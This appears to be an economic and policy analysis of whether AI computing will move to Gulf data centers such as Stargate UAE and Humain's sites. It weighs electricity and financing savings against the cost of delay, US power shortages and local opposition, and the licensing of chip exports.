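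Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE is higher, at $37.9 billion for 1 GW of computing equipment. Using that figure, the yearly cost rises to $8.4 billion and the saving falls to 4.4 percent, or about 3 percent after allowing for the extra cooling in the Gulf.

Other estimates vary widely. The brokerage Bernstein calculated $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia's figure was $50 billion to $60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein thought Nvidia was probably looking ahead to later, more expensive chips. The chairman of Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, has since put a gigawatt of the new Vera Rubin generation at $47 billion, according to Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. He put the annual electricity bill at $1.3 billion, which implies a high price of almost 15 cents per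 kWh if the site draws 1 GW in total. Even so, he expected the hardware's annual loss of value to be six times the electricity bill.

In Epoch AI's cost model for a typical American site, which also includes financing, maintenance, staff and taxes, each gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year. Electricity is 7 percent of that, so even free power would save only 7 percent. The lifespan of the chips matters far more, since the site costs about $13 billion a year if they last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven.

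Cheap power could somewhat extend the useful life of AI chips. Once a company has paid for its chips, the cost of running them is mostly electricity and upkeep. An American operator with limited power will want to replace old chips with new ones that do more work per kilowatt-hour. A Gulf operator with power to spare could run the old chips for longer and sell their output cheaply. These older chips would suit routine inference better than frontier training.

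### What a month of delay costs

A company builds a data center only if it expects a month of computing to be worth at least what it costs to provide. In the simple example, with $30 billion of capital and American power at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, that cost is $566 million a month. Five years of cheaper electricity saves $1.84 billion, which equals a little over three months of computing at that value. If the Gulf site opens four months after the American one, the delay costs more than the cheaper power saves.

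The table below varies the assumptions. Each row compares a Gulf site paying 4.8 cents with an American site of the same capital cost, both drawing 1 GW all year. The last two columns show how much the Gulf site gains or loses over five years if it opens later than the American site.

| Capital cost | American price per kWh | Saving per year | Share of yearly cost | Break-even delay | Two months later | Six months later |
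|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 7.5 cents | $237 million | 3.6% | 2.1 months | +$0.1 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| $30 billion | 9 cents | $368 million | 5.4% | 3.3 months | +$0.7 billion | −$1.6 billion |
| $30 billion | 12 cents | $631 million | 8.9% | 5.4 months | +$2.0 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| $37.9 billion | 9 cents | $368 million | 4.4% | 2.6 months | +$0.4 billion | −$2.3 billion |
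| $47 billion | 9 cents | $368 million | 3.6% | 2.2 months | +$0.1 billion | −$3.3 billion |

In every row of the table, a six-month delay costs more than the cheaper power saves, even when American power costs two and a half times the Saudi tariff. The table leaves out the cooling penalty. With Epoch AI's full cost model and the realistic saving of $140 million to $200 million, five years of Gulf power offsets only four to six weeks of delay.

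A more detailed model produced similar results. In *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimated what a 100 MW data center would be worth to a large cloud company in each of ten countries. They projected twelve years of revenue and costs, added the site's value at the end of that period, and discounted everything at 6 percent a year after inflation. In their model, a three-month delay cost the American site $178 million, a one-year delay cost $543 million, and doubling its electricity price cost $441 million.

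Cutting the American site's electricity price from 7.5 cents per kWh to the Saudi tariff would add about $160 million to the site's value, but a hot climate would reduce that gain by up to $60 million. A delay of less than two months would cancel out the remaining $100 million.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues mostly treat revenue from a late site as postponed, along with much of the capital spending. A delay costs more if the revenue is lost for good. They estimate that a 100 MW site running at full capacity earns nearly $200 million a month, or about $2 billion for a gigawatt. At that rate, five years of savings from cheaper power would be less than one month's lost revenue. The estimate is probably too high, because it is based on the price of renting chips by the hour, and large customers on long contracts pay less. But if chips arrive on schedule and then sit idle for lack of power, the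 revenue from their most lucrative months is lost, because rental prices fall as newer models come out.

Building in the Gulf can also be faster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE and 24 in the United States. This difference is the main reason the UAE ranks first in their model, with a site there worth 3.5 percent more than an American one. If American projects sped up by nine months, the United States would rank first.

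Those figures leave out the Iran war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also modeled a short war, with a six-month delay, higher construction costs and war insurance. In that case, the UAE site fell 1.7 percent behind the American one. In a prolonged war with a one-year delay, it fell 7.8 percent behind, and the UAE dropped to sixth place.

The UAE's two-month lead is too small to rely on. The 22-month estimate is based largely on Epoch AI's forecast for Stargate UAE, a single project with strong government backing. The project was announced in May 2025, so its first buildings would have to be running by about March 2027 to match the estimate.

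### The claim of a 30 percent saving

Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, promised the 30 percent cut in total cost of ownership in June 2025, at a product launch held by AMD, an American chipmaker that competes with Nvidia. He asked AI companies, "what if we reduce your cost of ownership by 30%?", according to the transcript (AMD, 2025). He said the cut would be relative to the lowest cost they could find anywhere in the world, but gave no calculation.

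Amin also credited AMD with helping Humain to "disrupt the TCO," so some of the promised saving presumably came from cheaper chips rather than cheaper electricity, and American data centers can buy those chips too.

Alshehri and colleagues repeat his figure as "up to 30%," but their own cost model does not support a saving that high. They assume that a Saudi data center costs $10,000 per kilowatt to build, lasts 15 years and pays 10 percent a year for its capital. Operations and maintenance add 10 percent of the construction cost each year. The site runs at 80 percent load with a PUE of 1.5 and pays 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour for power.

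With these inputs, each kilowatt of computing equipment at the Saudi site costs about $2,700 a year: $1,195 for capital, $1,000 for operations and maintenance, and $505 for electricity. Electricity is 19 percent of the total, so even free power could not save 30 percent. An otherwise identical American site with electricity at 9 cents per kWh and a PUE of 1.14 would cost about $2,910, which makes the Saudi site 7 percent cheaper. The Saudi site would be 30 percent cheaper only if American electricity cost about 21 cents per kWh.

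Even 7 percent is probably too high, because the model leaves out most of the cost of modern AI chips. In the model, construction costs $10 billion per gigawatt, about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE, and the hardware lasts 15 years without replacement. A higher hardware cost would make electricity a smaller share of the total. Alshehri and colleagues conclude that further cuts to electricity tariffs would bring only limited benefits, and that having efficient chips and keeping them busy matters more.

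Under these assumptions, the Saudi site loses its entire cost advantage if its load falls from 80 to 73 percent while the American site stays at 80. That makes Marks's doubts about demand a bigger concern than the tariff. An investor might do better with a full data center in Texas than with a cheaper one in Riyadh that has too few customers.

Supporters also point to cheaper land, though land is only about 1 percent of an American AI data center's capital cost, by Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate. Saudi industrial land costs $10 to $50 per square meter, compared with $150 to $600 in American hubs such as Northern Virginia, according to Arab News' *Big tech bets on Saudi deserts for digital infrastructure*. But gigawatt campuses are usually built where land is cheaper than in Virginia.

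*AI Data Centers*, a Boston Consulting Group paper (Werlé, Hamady and colleagues, 2025), puts Middle Eastern leasing costs at up to 50 percent below the global average. Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment make up about a third of the capital cost in Epoch AI's breakdown, so halving that part would save more than cheap electricity does. However, 50 percent is the best case, and the comparison is with the global average rather than with Texas. Gulf landlords also buy their transformers and chillers on the world market, so a rent that low would probably need a subsidy.

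Werlé and colleagues also mention low taxes, but American states already compete on tax. In the Carnegie model, the states' incentives are worth $338 million to a 100 MW site, more than twice the value of the Saudi electricity tariff.

### Cheap state capital

Gulf sovereign funds could also offer cheaper financing. American technology companies used to pay for data centers mostly out of their own cash, but spending by the five largest was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The companies increasingly have to borrow, so interest rates matter more to them.

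Bonds for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana carried a yield of 6.58 percent, Werlé and colleagues report, which suggests what American borrowers pay. A company that borrowed $30 billion at that rate and repaid it in equal installments over five years would pay $7.23 billion a year. If a state fund lent at two percentage points less, the company would pay $6.85 billion, saving $386 million a year, slightly more than the simple estimate of the electricity saving. At 3 percent interest, it would save $684 million a year.

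Together, the cheaper loan and the Saudi tariff would save about 9 percent of the combined cost of capital and electricity. Even free electricity and an interest-free loan would save only 25 percent. To deliver Amin's 30 percent, Humain would also need much cheaper hardware or buildings, or it would have to rent out its data centers at a loss.

Cheap financing, like cheap power, costs the state that provides it. A wealth fund that lends at 3 percent gives up whatever it could have earned elsewhere. Money is also easier to move than electricity. The UAE has agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centers, so its capital can lower costs in Texas as well as in Abu Dhabi. Cheap financing gives the Gulf an advantage only if the funds offer better terms for building there.

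Private lenders may offer worse terms for Gulf projects. If they charged two percentage points more for a site within range of Iranian missiles, the extra interest would be $394 million a year, more than the Saudi electricity tariff saves.

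## Whether power shortages in the United States push AI computing abroad

Power shortages and local opposition are delaying data centers in the United States, but so far they have pushed very little AI computing to the Gulf. Developers have mostly moved to other American sites or generated their own power. The Gulf could gain more starting in 2028, when many of the projects that American voters and regulators are now delaying would have opened.

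### The argument for relocation

The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization, published an early version of the argument in January 2025. In *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim extrapolated from recent growth in chip supply and estimated that AI data centers worldwide could need 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. They warned that if the United States did not clear its power bottlenecks, American companies might have to build abroad, which would weaken the country's lead in computing and make its technology easier to steal. RAND presented these risks as a reason to build faster at home.

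Others have used the same premise to explain the Gulf's appeal. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, interviewed two analysts in May 2025, just after President Trump announced the Gulf deals. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security said the American buildup was "starting to stall" because of energy constraints and permitting, while Gulf governments could override their own laws overnight. Egan still wanted the world's largest data centers to stay in the United States. Georgia Adamson of CSIS said Amazon, Google and Microsoft saw the UAE as a source of energy and capital they argued were lacking at home.

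Shortly before the Iran war, CSIS described the Gulf states as "increasingly indispensable" to the global expansion of AI. AGSI's more recent paper, *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, concludes that demand for power and public opposition to data centers are leading Silicon Valley to explore moving some of its computing offshore. OpenAI has announced plans for 10 GW of Nvidia systems and another 10 GW of custom chips from Broadcom, and most Americans do not want a data center near them.

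The Trump administration instead said the Abu Dhabi campus would help American companies serve customers in Africa, Europe and Asia, The Cipher Brief reported at the time. In its launch statement, the Commerce Department emphasized that nearly half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE. An American company that builds in Abu Dhabi to serve customers in India is expanding, and it might do so even if Virginia had power to spare. Computing has moved abroad only if it would otherwise have gone to an American site.

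AI computing would move to the Gulf on a large scale only if American projects could not get power in a reasonable time and their developers could not find a better site elsewhere in the country. The Gulf would also have to be a better choice than other foreign locations, and the work would have to be suitable to run there.

### What delays American projects

The developer of a large data center normally starts by asking the local utility or grid operator for a connection. Engineers then study whether the existing lines and power stations can handle the extra load. If not, someone has to build new ones, which can take much longer than building the data center. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) says that securing power this way takes years in some parts of the country. AGSI cites an International Energy Agency estimate that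 grid constraints could delay about 20 percent of planned data centers, which is a serious problem for the industry but also suggests that most projects can connect on time.

Power equipment is also scarce. GE Vernova, the largest American maker of gas turbines, ended 2025 with orders and reserved production slots for about 80 GW, roughly four years of output at the pace it planned to reach in mid-2026. AGSI reports that imports met 71 percent of American demand for large power transformers in 2023, and new White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment could lengthen the wait for transformers. The turbine shortage does little to strengthen the case for building in the Gulf, because Gulf utilities face it too, but the import restrictions affect only the United States.

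Governments have also begun to stop projects. Korolov (2026) reports in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that in mid-July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on new data centers, planned to last a year, and that 127 other American jurisdictions had similar bans. The trade publication DCD reported that in September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, voted to pause new applications.

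The bans covered only a small part of the country in August, since the United States has more than 3,000 counties and many of the jurisdictions on the list are towns. But their effect on projects is growing quickly. Korolov cites a count by Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, showing that between January and March 2026 opponents stopped or held up at least 75 projects with a combined value of roughly $130 billion, about as much as in all of 2025. Those projects would total about 3 GW if their values include chips, at Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, or about 9 GW if the values cover only buildings and power equipment. Some of the projects will still open, but late.

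### The pause in Texas

Texas matters most to the argument because developers who could not get power in Virginia have often gone there. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection to the state's main grid and said no project could move forward until it was complete, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Utility Dive reported that the grid operator, ERCOT, aimed to finish by December 10, after which connections could resume. For a project otherwise ready to start, a delay of a little over four months would cost more than the project would save from five years of cheap Gulf electricity.

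Few of the projects were that close to starting. ERCOT had requests for 474 GW of new connections, more than five times the Texas grid's record demand, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement for Data Center Projects* (2026). Data centers made up about 90 percent of the total, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is about 427 GW, close to the average electricity use of the United States. Developers will build only a small part of it. They often request power at several sites before choosing one, and some applicants have neither a tenant nor financing. An audit that removed such requests could shorten the wait for serious projects.

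The audit also includes a request for what ERCOT calls community impact information from projects of 25 MW or more. This covers tax breaks, water use, noise and ownership, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Regulators told a state House committee in August that they had no explicit authority over these matters and would rely on voluntary statements from developers. ERCOT now wants to publish the projects' water, power and noise figures. By December 3, only six of more than 400 projects had agreed, according to *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details* (Foxhall, 2026).

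Such secrecy may save developers some trouble in the short run, but it is a poor way to win over suspicious neighbors. It also gives the Texas legislature a reason to require disclosure when it meets in 2027.

Texas has not turned against the industry altogether. In September its utility commission adopted softer connection rules than those it had proposed in March, dropping a non-refundable fee and giving developers more time to start drawing power, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*. Developers with real projects will welcome the extra time. But the fee would have discouraged speculative requests, so dropping it may keep the queue long.

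### Public opinion and the midterm elections

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent of Americans surveyed on March 2–18, 2026, opposed building AI data centers in their area. Forty-eight percent of respondents were strongly opposed, while 7 percent were strongly in favor. By comparison, 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant. Opposition to data centers was at least 63 percent in every region of the country, so developers can't avoid it just by moving to another region.

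In a second poll, opposition to "new data centers" in respondents' areas rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent between June 16 and July 19, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). The later survey covered 1,320 adult citizens, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents were opposed.

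The 12-point rise in Annenberg's own results is better evidence of a trend than the apparent fall in opposition from Gallup's 71 percent in spring to Annenberg's 61 percent in summer. Unlike Gallup, Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed the projects, and 25 percent did. Only Gallup's question named artificial intelligence. Both differences probably raised Gallup's figure.

Greater familiarity with AI will probably not reverse local opposition to data centers. Annenberg found that people who used AI often were less worried about its effect on the country, but 60 percent of them still opposed a local data center, almost the same share as among people who never used it. Half of the opponents in Gallup's follow-up survey mentioned heavy use of resources such as water and energy, and about a fifth mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Developers can address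 those complaints. New York plans to use its moratorium to require data centers to pay more for electricity or supply their own.

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, and that Keisha Lance Bottoms, the governor-elect of Georgia, had called for a pause on construction. Democrats also won control of the Georgia commission that regulates electricity prices for the first time since 1996. Ruddock cautions that one issue rarely decides a statewide race, and voters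 were also angry about prices and the Trump administration.

Local ballot measures are clearer evidence, since they asked about data centers directly. *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026) reports that voters approved 40 of 41 measures to restrict them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) relays a count of ten states with such votes, while Ruddock counts thirteen, perhaps by including other kinds of measures. In Ohio, several towns approved bans or tight limits with more than 70 percent of the vote. The results show that organized opponents can win almost anywhere they force a vote, but they do not represent the whole country, because these places usually held the votes when residents were already upset.

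OpenAI responded within days by announcing a compact with the communities around its data centers, which it now calls "compute campuses" (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*). OpenAI would have little reason to do this if it had given up on building in the United States.

### How tight the shortage is

Waits for power in the United States are long for an industry that wants to build a gigawatt in a year, but other countries have them too. According to Brookings, few countries get power to new data centers faster than the United States does. The paper gives no figures for this, but the claim is consistent with the Carnegie estimates, in which a typical American project takes only two months longer than an Emirati one. If American developers usually waited five years for electricity, the difference would be much larger.

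Data centers can get power sooner than the grid queues suggest, partly because developers generate it on site, or "behind the meter", with gas turbines, engines or fuel cells. If a grid connection follows years later, the generators become backup. Brookings finds that American developers are building such plants faster than developers in most other major economies.

On-site power usually costs more than grid power. Small turbines waste more fuel, and a site without a grid connection needs spare generators for repairs and breakdowns. If this raises the price from 9 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, a site that draws 1 GW all year would pay an extra $263 million, less than half the value of a month of computing in the simple example used earlier. Almost any developer with chips on order would pay that much extra to start a few months sooner.

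Turbine supply limits how much on-site power the industry can build. Developers of on-site plants compete with utilities for the same turbines, and they need spare capacity, so supplying 1 GW reliably may take 1.3 GW of generators. Neighbors may also object more to a power station's noise and exhaust than they did to the data center. On-site power lets developers avoid grid delays, but it doesn't help in counties that have banned data centers.

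RAND was right that demand would strain the American grid. Its estimate that a single training run might need 1 GW at one location by 2028 now looks low, given that companies are planning campuses of several gigawatts. RAND also warned that AI computing could move abroad if the United States failed to remove its bottlenecks. Nearly two years later the bottlenecks remain, but companies have found ways to build around most of them. The largest site that an American AI developer has commissioned in the Gulf had not begun operating by early December 2026.

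### Where displaced projects go

A developer who loses a site in Virginia or Ohio usually looks for another in the United States first. Chips used there don't need an export license, lenders know the law, and the company can move its existing staff. Korolov mentions a campus in Louisiana with a planned load of 5 GW, as much as the whole Abu Dhabi campus. SpaceX, which owns xAI and has a Saudi site that is still only a plan, is putting its largest new projects in Texas and Arizona.

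Building elsewhere in the United States becomes harder as opposition to data centers spreads. Developers went to Texas, Ohio and Georgia to escape crowded markets, and all three states will soon have governors who campaigned against the industry. Still, the country has many counties, and a developer needs only one that is willing and has a gas pipeline or a strong transmission line.

Companies that do go abroad have several choices besides the Gulf:

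- The Nordic countries have hydropower, cold air and stable governments. In July 2025, OpenAI announced a site near Narvik in northern Norway with a planned capacity of 230 MW. In such a cool climate, about a third more of a site's power reaches the chips than in Saudi Arabia.
- Canada has hydropower in Quebec and gas in Alberta, and is close to American customers. It also has queues. Alberta's grid operator received requests for about 16 GW from large users, mostly data centers, and in June 2025 it limited new connections to 1.2 GW through 2028.
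- Australia has sun, land and a close alliance with the United States. Amazon announced in June 2025 that it would spend 20 billion Australian dollars on data centers there over five years.

The Gulf differs from these countries mainly in having sovereign funds eager to pay for several gigawatts of someone else's data centers in one place. Norway's fund is larger than any Gulf state's, but its policy is to invest abroad. The alternatives are good enough for a company that needs 200 MW, but the UAE has few rivals outside the United States for one that wants 5 GW with much of the money included.

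The war weakens that advantage. Brookings reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the region on March 1, 2026. In the Carnegie model, a prolonged war drops the UAE from first place to sixth as a data center site, behind the United States and four other countries. An American power shortage could therefore push computing abroad without sending much of it to the Gulf.

### Which work can move

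Training is physically the easiest AI work to move abroad. No customer is waiting for each answer during a training run, so the chips can just as well be in Abu Dhabi as in Texas, as long as they are close to one another. Brookings describes training as far less dependent on location than inference, which benefits from being near its users.

Distance imposes a minimum delay on inference. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km a second, and New York is about 11,000 km from Abu Dhabi, so a message and its reply need at least 110 milliseconds. Cables do not follow the shortest route, so the real figure is probably nearer 200 milliseconds. That is too slow for some voice conversations and for software that completes programmers' code as they type. But someone who waits ten seconds for a long written answer will not notice the extra delay, and an AI agent that exchanged 500 messages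 with a computer in Virginia over an hour would lose less than two minutes to it.

More people are giving AI agents tasks that take minutes or hours, so the kinds of inference that can move abroad are growing. Inference is also growing as a share of all computing, though how fast is unclear. Brookings cites the International Energy Agency's finding that AI's energy use has "shifted decisively" from training to inference, and a McKinsey projection that inference will use more energy than training from 2027. It also cites a 2025 report in which the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI considered the trend uncertain, because more demand could lead companies to train larger models.

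Commercially, the order is reversed, and training is the hardest work to attract. Marks points out that the leading American laboratories have committed most of their training compute through 2027, which leaves only marginal training runs. A laboratory would also have to decide whether to put its most valuable model weights under a legal system that has not settled who controls them, a decision it would not face in Louisiana. Marks asks, for example, whether Riyadh could block an American demand for information about a model trained in Saudi Arabia.

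Size is another obstacle. The largest training runs need their chips at one site, or at a few sites with very fast links between them. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would be small compared with the newest American campuses, and a laboratory would gain little by splitting a frontier run between Texas and a site 13,000 km away. The full gigawatt could support a large training run, but by 2028 frontier runs will probably use larger sites.

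That leaves the Gulf with inference for customers in its region, plus work that is easy to move, such as overnight document processing or producing training data. Serving local customers doesn't move computing out of the United States, so only the movable work could relieve American power shortages. The Gulf has to compete for that work on price, and its cheaper electricity saves only a small part of the total cost.

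### Chips or power

A Gulf data center adds to the world's computing if power is scarce, because a site with electricity in Abu Dhabi can run chips that would otherwise go unused. If chips are scarce instead, every chip in Abu Dhabi is one that an American data center could have used.

To compare the two inputs, chips can be measured by the power they need. Leaving out the rest of the world, the amount of computing in use is then:

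Computing in use = the smaller of (chips available) and (US power ready + Gulf power ready)

The table below shows three invented cases with a 1 GW Gulf site that receives its chips first. All figures are in gigawatts.

| Chips available | US power ready | US use without the Gulf site | US use with the Gulf site | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 10.5 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | +0.5 |
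| 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 | +1 |

The United States loses as much computing as the Gulf gains in the first case, where chips are scarce, and loses nothing in the last, where power is scarce. The middle case is probably common, since companies try to order chips and power in matching amounts and are rarely wrong by much.

In late 2025, power appears to have been a tighter limit than chips for at least some companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that November that the company's main problem was a lack of powered buildings, and that it could end up storing chips it had nowhere to plug in. A Gulf site would have helped Microsoft then. But Nvidia was selling every chip it could make, so a chip Microsoft could not use would have gone to another buyer with power available. For the industry as a whole, the chip supply was probably already the limit.

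In January 2026, C.C. Wei, the chief executive of TSMC, which manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, told investors that he had asked cloud companies whether they had enough electricity. He said they replied that they had planned their power supply years ahead and that the bottleneck was TSMC's chips.

Chips probably remained a tighter limit than power in late 2026. Companies were still raising their construction targets, and those with chips could power them with on-site plants. If chips were the tighter limit, the first buildings in Abu Dhabi will mostly take chips that American sites could have used. The effect is small so far because those buildings total only 200 MW.

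The balance could change by the time the full gigawatt is finished. A moratorium passed in 2026 would mainly stop projects due to open in 2028 or later, since data centers opening in 2026 already have their permits and power connections. Meanwhile, TSMC and its suppliers are adding capacity, so chips could become easier to get just as American sites become harder to find. That possibility is a stronger argument for the Gulf projects than today's shortage, but it depends on state legislatures that have not yet met and on how many turbines manufacturers can deliver.

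The test leaves out financing. American technology companies increasingly have to borrow to build, and Gulf funds could pay for chips that nobody else would have ordered. Over a few years, the extra orders would lead manufacturers to build more factories, so not every chip bought for Abu Dhabi would mean one fewer for Texas. Within a single year, though, factory output is close to fixed, and an extra buyer mostly delays someone else's order.

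American companies can also keep control of computing that moves abroad. Adamson told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that American cloud companies were to operate about 80 percent of the computing capacity going to the UAE. If OpenAI uses a chip in Abu Dhabi, an American company still has the computing power, but the chip is outside the United States. People who care mainly about American companies' access to compute can therefore tolerate some displacement, while those who care where frontier compute is located, as Egan does, have more reason to object.

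### Gulf and American capacity compared

The Gulf still has a small share of the world's AI computing. In a dataset of AI supercomputers that Epoch AI published in April 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of total computing performance, China about 15 percent, and all other countries together about 10 percent. The dataset is old and covered only a fraction of the world's machines, but no Gulf site large enough to change the ranking has opened since.

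The table below compares the Gulf projects described earlier with a few American ones. The American rows are examples and do not add up to a national total.

| Project or group | Capacity | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | 0.2 GW | Built, in testing |
| Stargate UAE, remainder | 0.8 GW | Crews mobilizing |
| Microsoft and Khazna, UAE | 0.2 GW | First part due by the end of 2026 |
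| Humain at Oxagon | 0.1 GW | Under construction |
| SpaceX | 3.6 GW | Under construction in November |
| Louisiana campus | 5 GW | Planned full load |
| Data center requests in Texas | About 427 GW | Waiting for the audit, mostly speculative |

By a generous count, the Gulf has 1.3 GW built or on the way. SpaceX alone has almost three times as much under construction. It is aiming for about 13 GW in 2027 and may well miss that target, but half of it would still be five times the Gulf total.

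The American lead in existing data centers is larger still. American data centers used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023, an average load of about 20 GW. Saudi Arabia's data centers of all kinds had a capacity of 467 MW in early 2026.

The long-term plans are closer in size, because the Gulf plans to build far more than it has so far. The Abu Dhabi campus and Humain's 2034 target together come to more than 11 GW, a little over half of the 20 GW of Nvidia and Broadcom hardware that OpenAI alone has announced. OpenAI has so far committed to 1 GW in Abu Dhabi, a twentieth of that 20 GW.

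## How the Gulf deals and chip export licenses work

At Stargate UAE, an Emirati company is paying for the buildings and probably the chips, and American companies will run them. Since July 2026, G42, OpenAI and Oracle have been able to receive the chips without a US export license. But G42's exemption expires in April 2027, when most of the site will still have no chips. Humain still needs licenses.

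### Who builds, owns and operates Stargate UAE

The project is based on the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, an agreement the American and Emirati governments made in May 2025. In outline, the United States would let the UAE have large numbers of advanced chips, and the UAE would keep them secure and invest in American data centers. A week later, G42 and its partners announced Stargate UAE.

IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* reports that G42 is paying for the construction and that OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data center. When the partners announced the project, they had agreed on only the first 200 MW. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reports that Khazna is building the one-gigawatt data center in five phases. Nvidia supplies the chips, in GB300 systems, and Cisco supplies the network. Emirati state utilities provide the electricity.

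Chips are the largest expense. If G42 owns them, as Epoch AI thinks likely, OpenAI is renting nearly everything it uses in Abu Dhabi. G42 would then bear the loss if the chips became obsolete early or OpenAI stopped paying. A long lease could shift some of that risk to OpenAI, but the launch statement includes no terms. Based on the earlier cost estimates, G42 would need roughly $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion a year from the first 200 MW to recover its spending over five years and pay for power, before interest or profit.

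Some of that rent may start out as Emirati money. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment fund chaired by Sheikh Tahnoun, was a main backer of OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024 (Phenomenal World, *Nvidia in the Gulf*, 2026). In November 2026, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing taking part in another round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, 2026).

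Abu Dhabi's investments in OpenAI make the company's tenancy weaker evidence that outside customers want Gulf data centers, although OpenAI also gets money from many other investors and paying customers. The investments also concentrate Abu Dhabi's risk, because it would lose as both a shareholder and a landlord if OpenAI got into trouble.

The other four gigawatts of the campus also need tenants. In September 2025, G42 was negotiating with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI but had no agreements, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). The talks with Google and Microsoft were the furthest along.

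### How Humain's deals differ

The Public Investment Fund and Saudi Aramco own Humain, with Aramco holding 49 percent, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Humain is borrowing to buy chips and build power connections while it signs up customers. It has no tenant like OpenAI that has agreed to help operate a gigawatt of capacity.

In November 2026, Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, as reported in Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Up to $293 million is for chips that would draw about 25 MW, and up to $373 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve 1 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies. These loans turn a little over half of the fund's nonbinding $1.2 billion commitment into contracts.

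The chip loan would cover less than half the cost of the hardware, which comes to about $750 million for 25 MW at Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt. Humain would have to raise the rest elsewhere. Nexithon Technologies takes the larger grid loan as a sign that Saudi Arabia is shorter of power connections than of chips. That may be right, but the grid loan could also be larger because any developer has to build the substations first and can add chips in stages as customers sign.

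Humain also has a preliminary plan to buy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, some of them for data centers in the United States. In October 2026 it announced a much smaller deployment of about 27,000 chips in Saudi Arabia (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*). Like Abu Dhabi, Humain has invested in a prospective tenant. Phenomenal World cites a report that Humain put $3 billion into xAI.

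| | Stargate UAE | Humain |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | G42, through Khazna | Humain, with partners such as DataVolt |
| Electricity | State utilities | State utilities, with Humain borrowing for grid connections |
| Chips | Probably G42 | Humain for its own sites. Unclear for the xAI site |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle | Humain, or the customer |
| Main customers | OpenAI | xAI (planned), Nebius, an unnamed American company |
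| Permission for chips | No license until April 2027 if G42 buys them, no end date if OpenAI or Oracle does | License required |

### Why the chips need permission

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a license. Whether an AI chip needs one depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going, and where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters. When applying for a license, the exporter names the company that will receive the chips and the companies that will use them. BIS consults other departments, including Defense, and can attach conditions to the license.

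Exporters have needed licenses to send the most advanced chips to the Gulf since November 2023. BIS extended its controls on China to several other groups of countries, mainly to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were both in one of these groups, D:4, which was originally drawn up to control missile technology.

A company with headquarters in China or Macau needs a license wherever it operates. According to Wise (2026), BIS confirmed this on May 31, 2026, because the withdrawal of a later rule had left it in doubt. A Chinese company's data center in Abu Dhabi is therefore subject to the same requirement as one in Shanghai.

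### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule gave close allies nearly unrestricted access to chips and continued to bar China and other countries under arms embargoes. Most other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, each had a base limit equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027.

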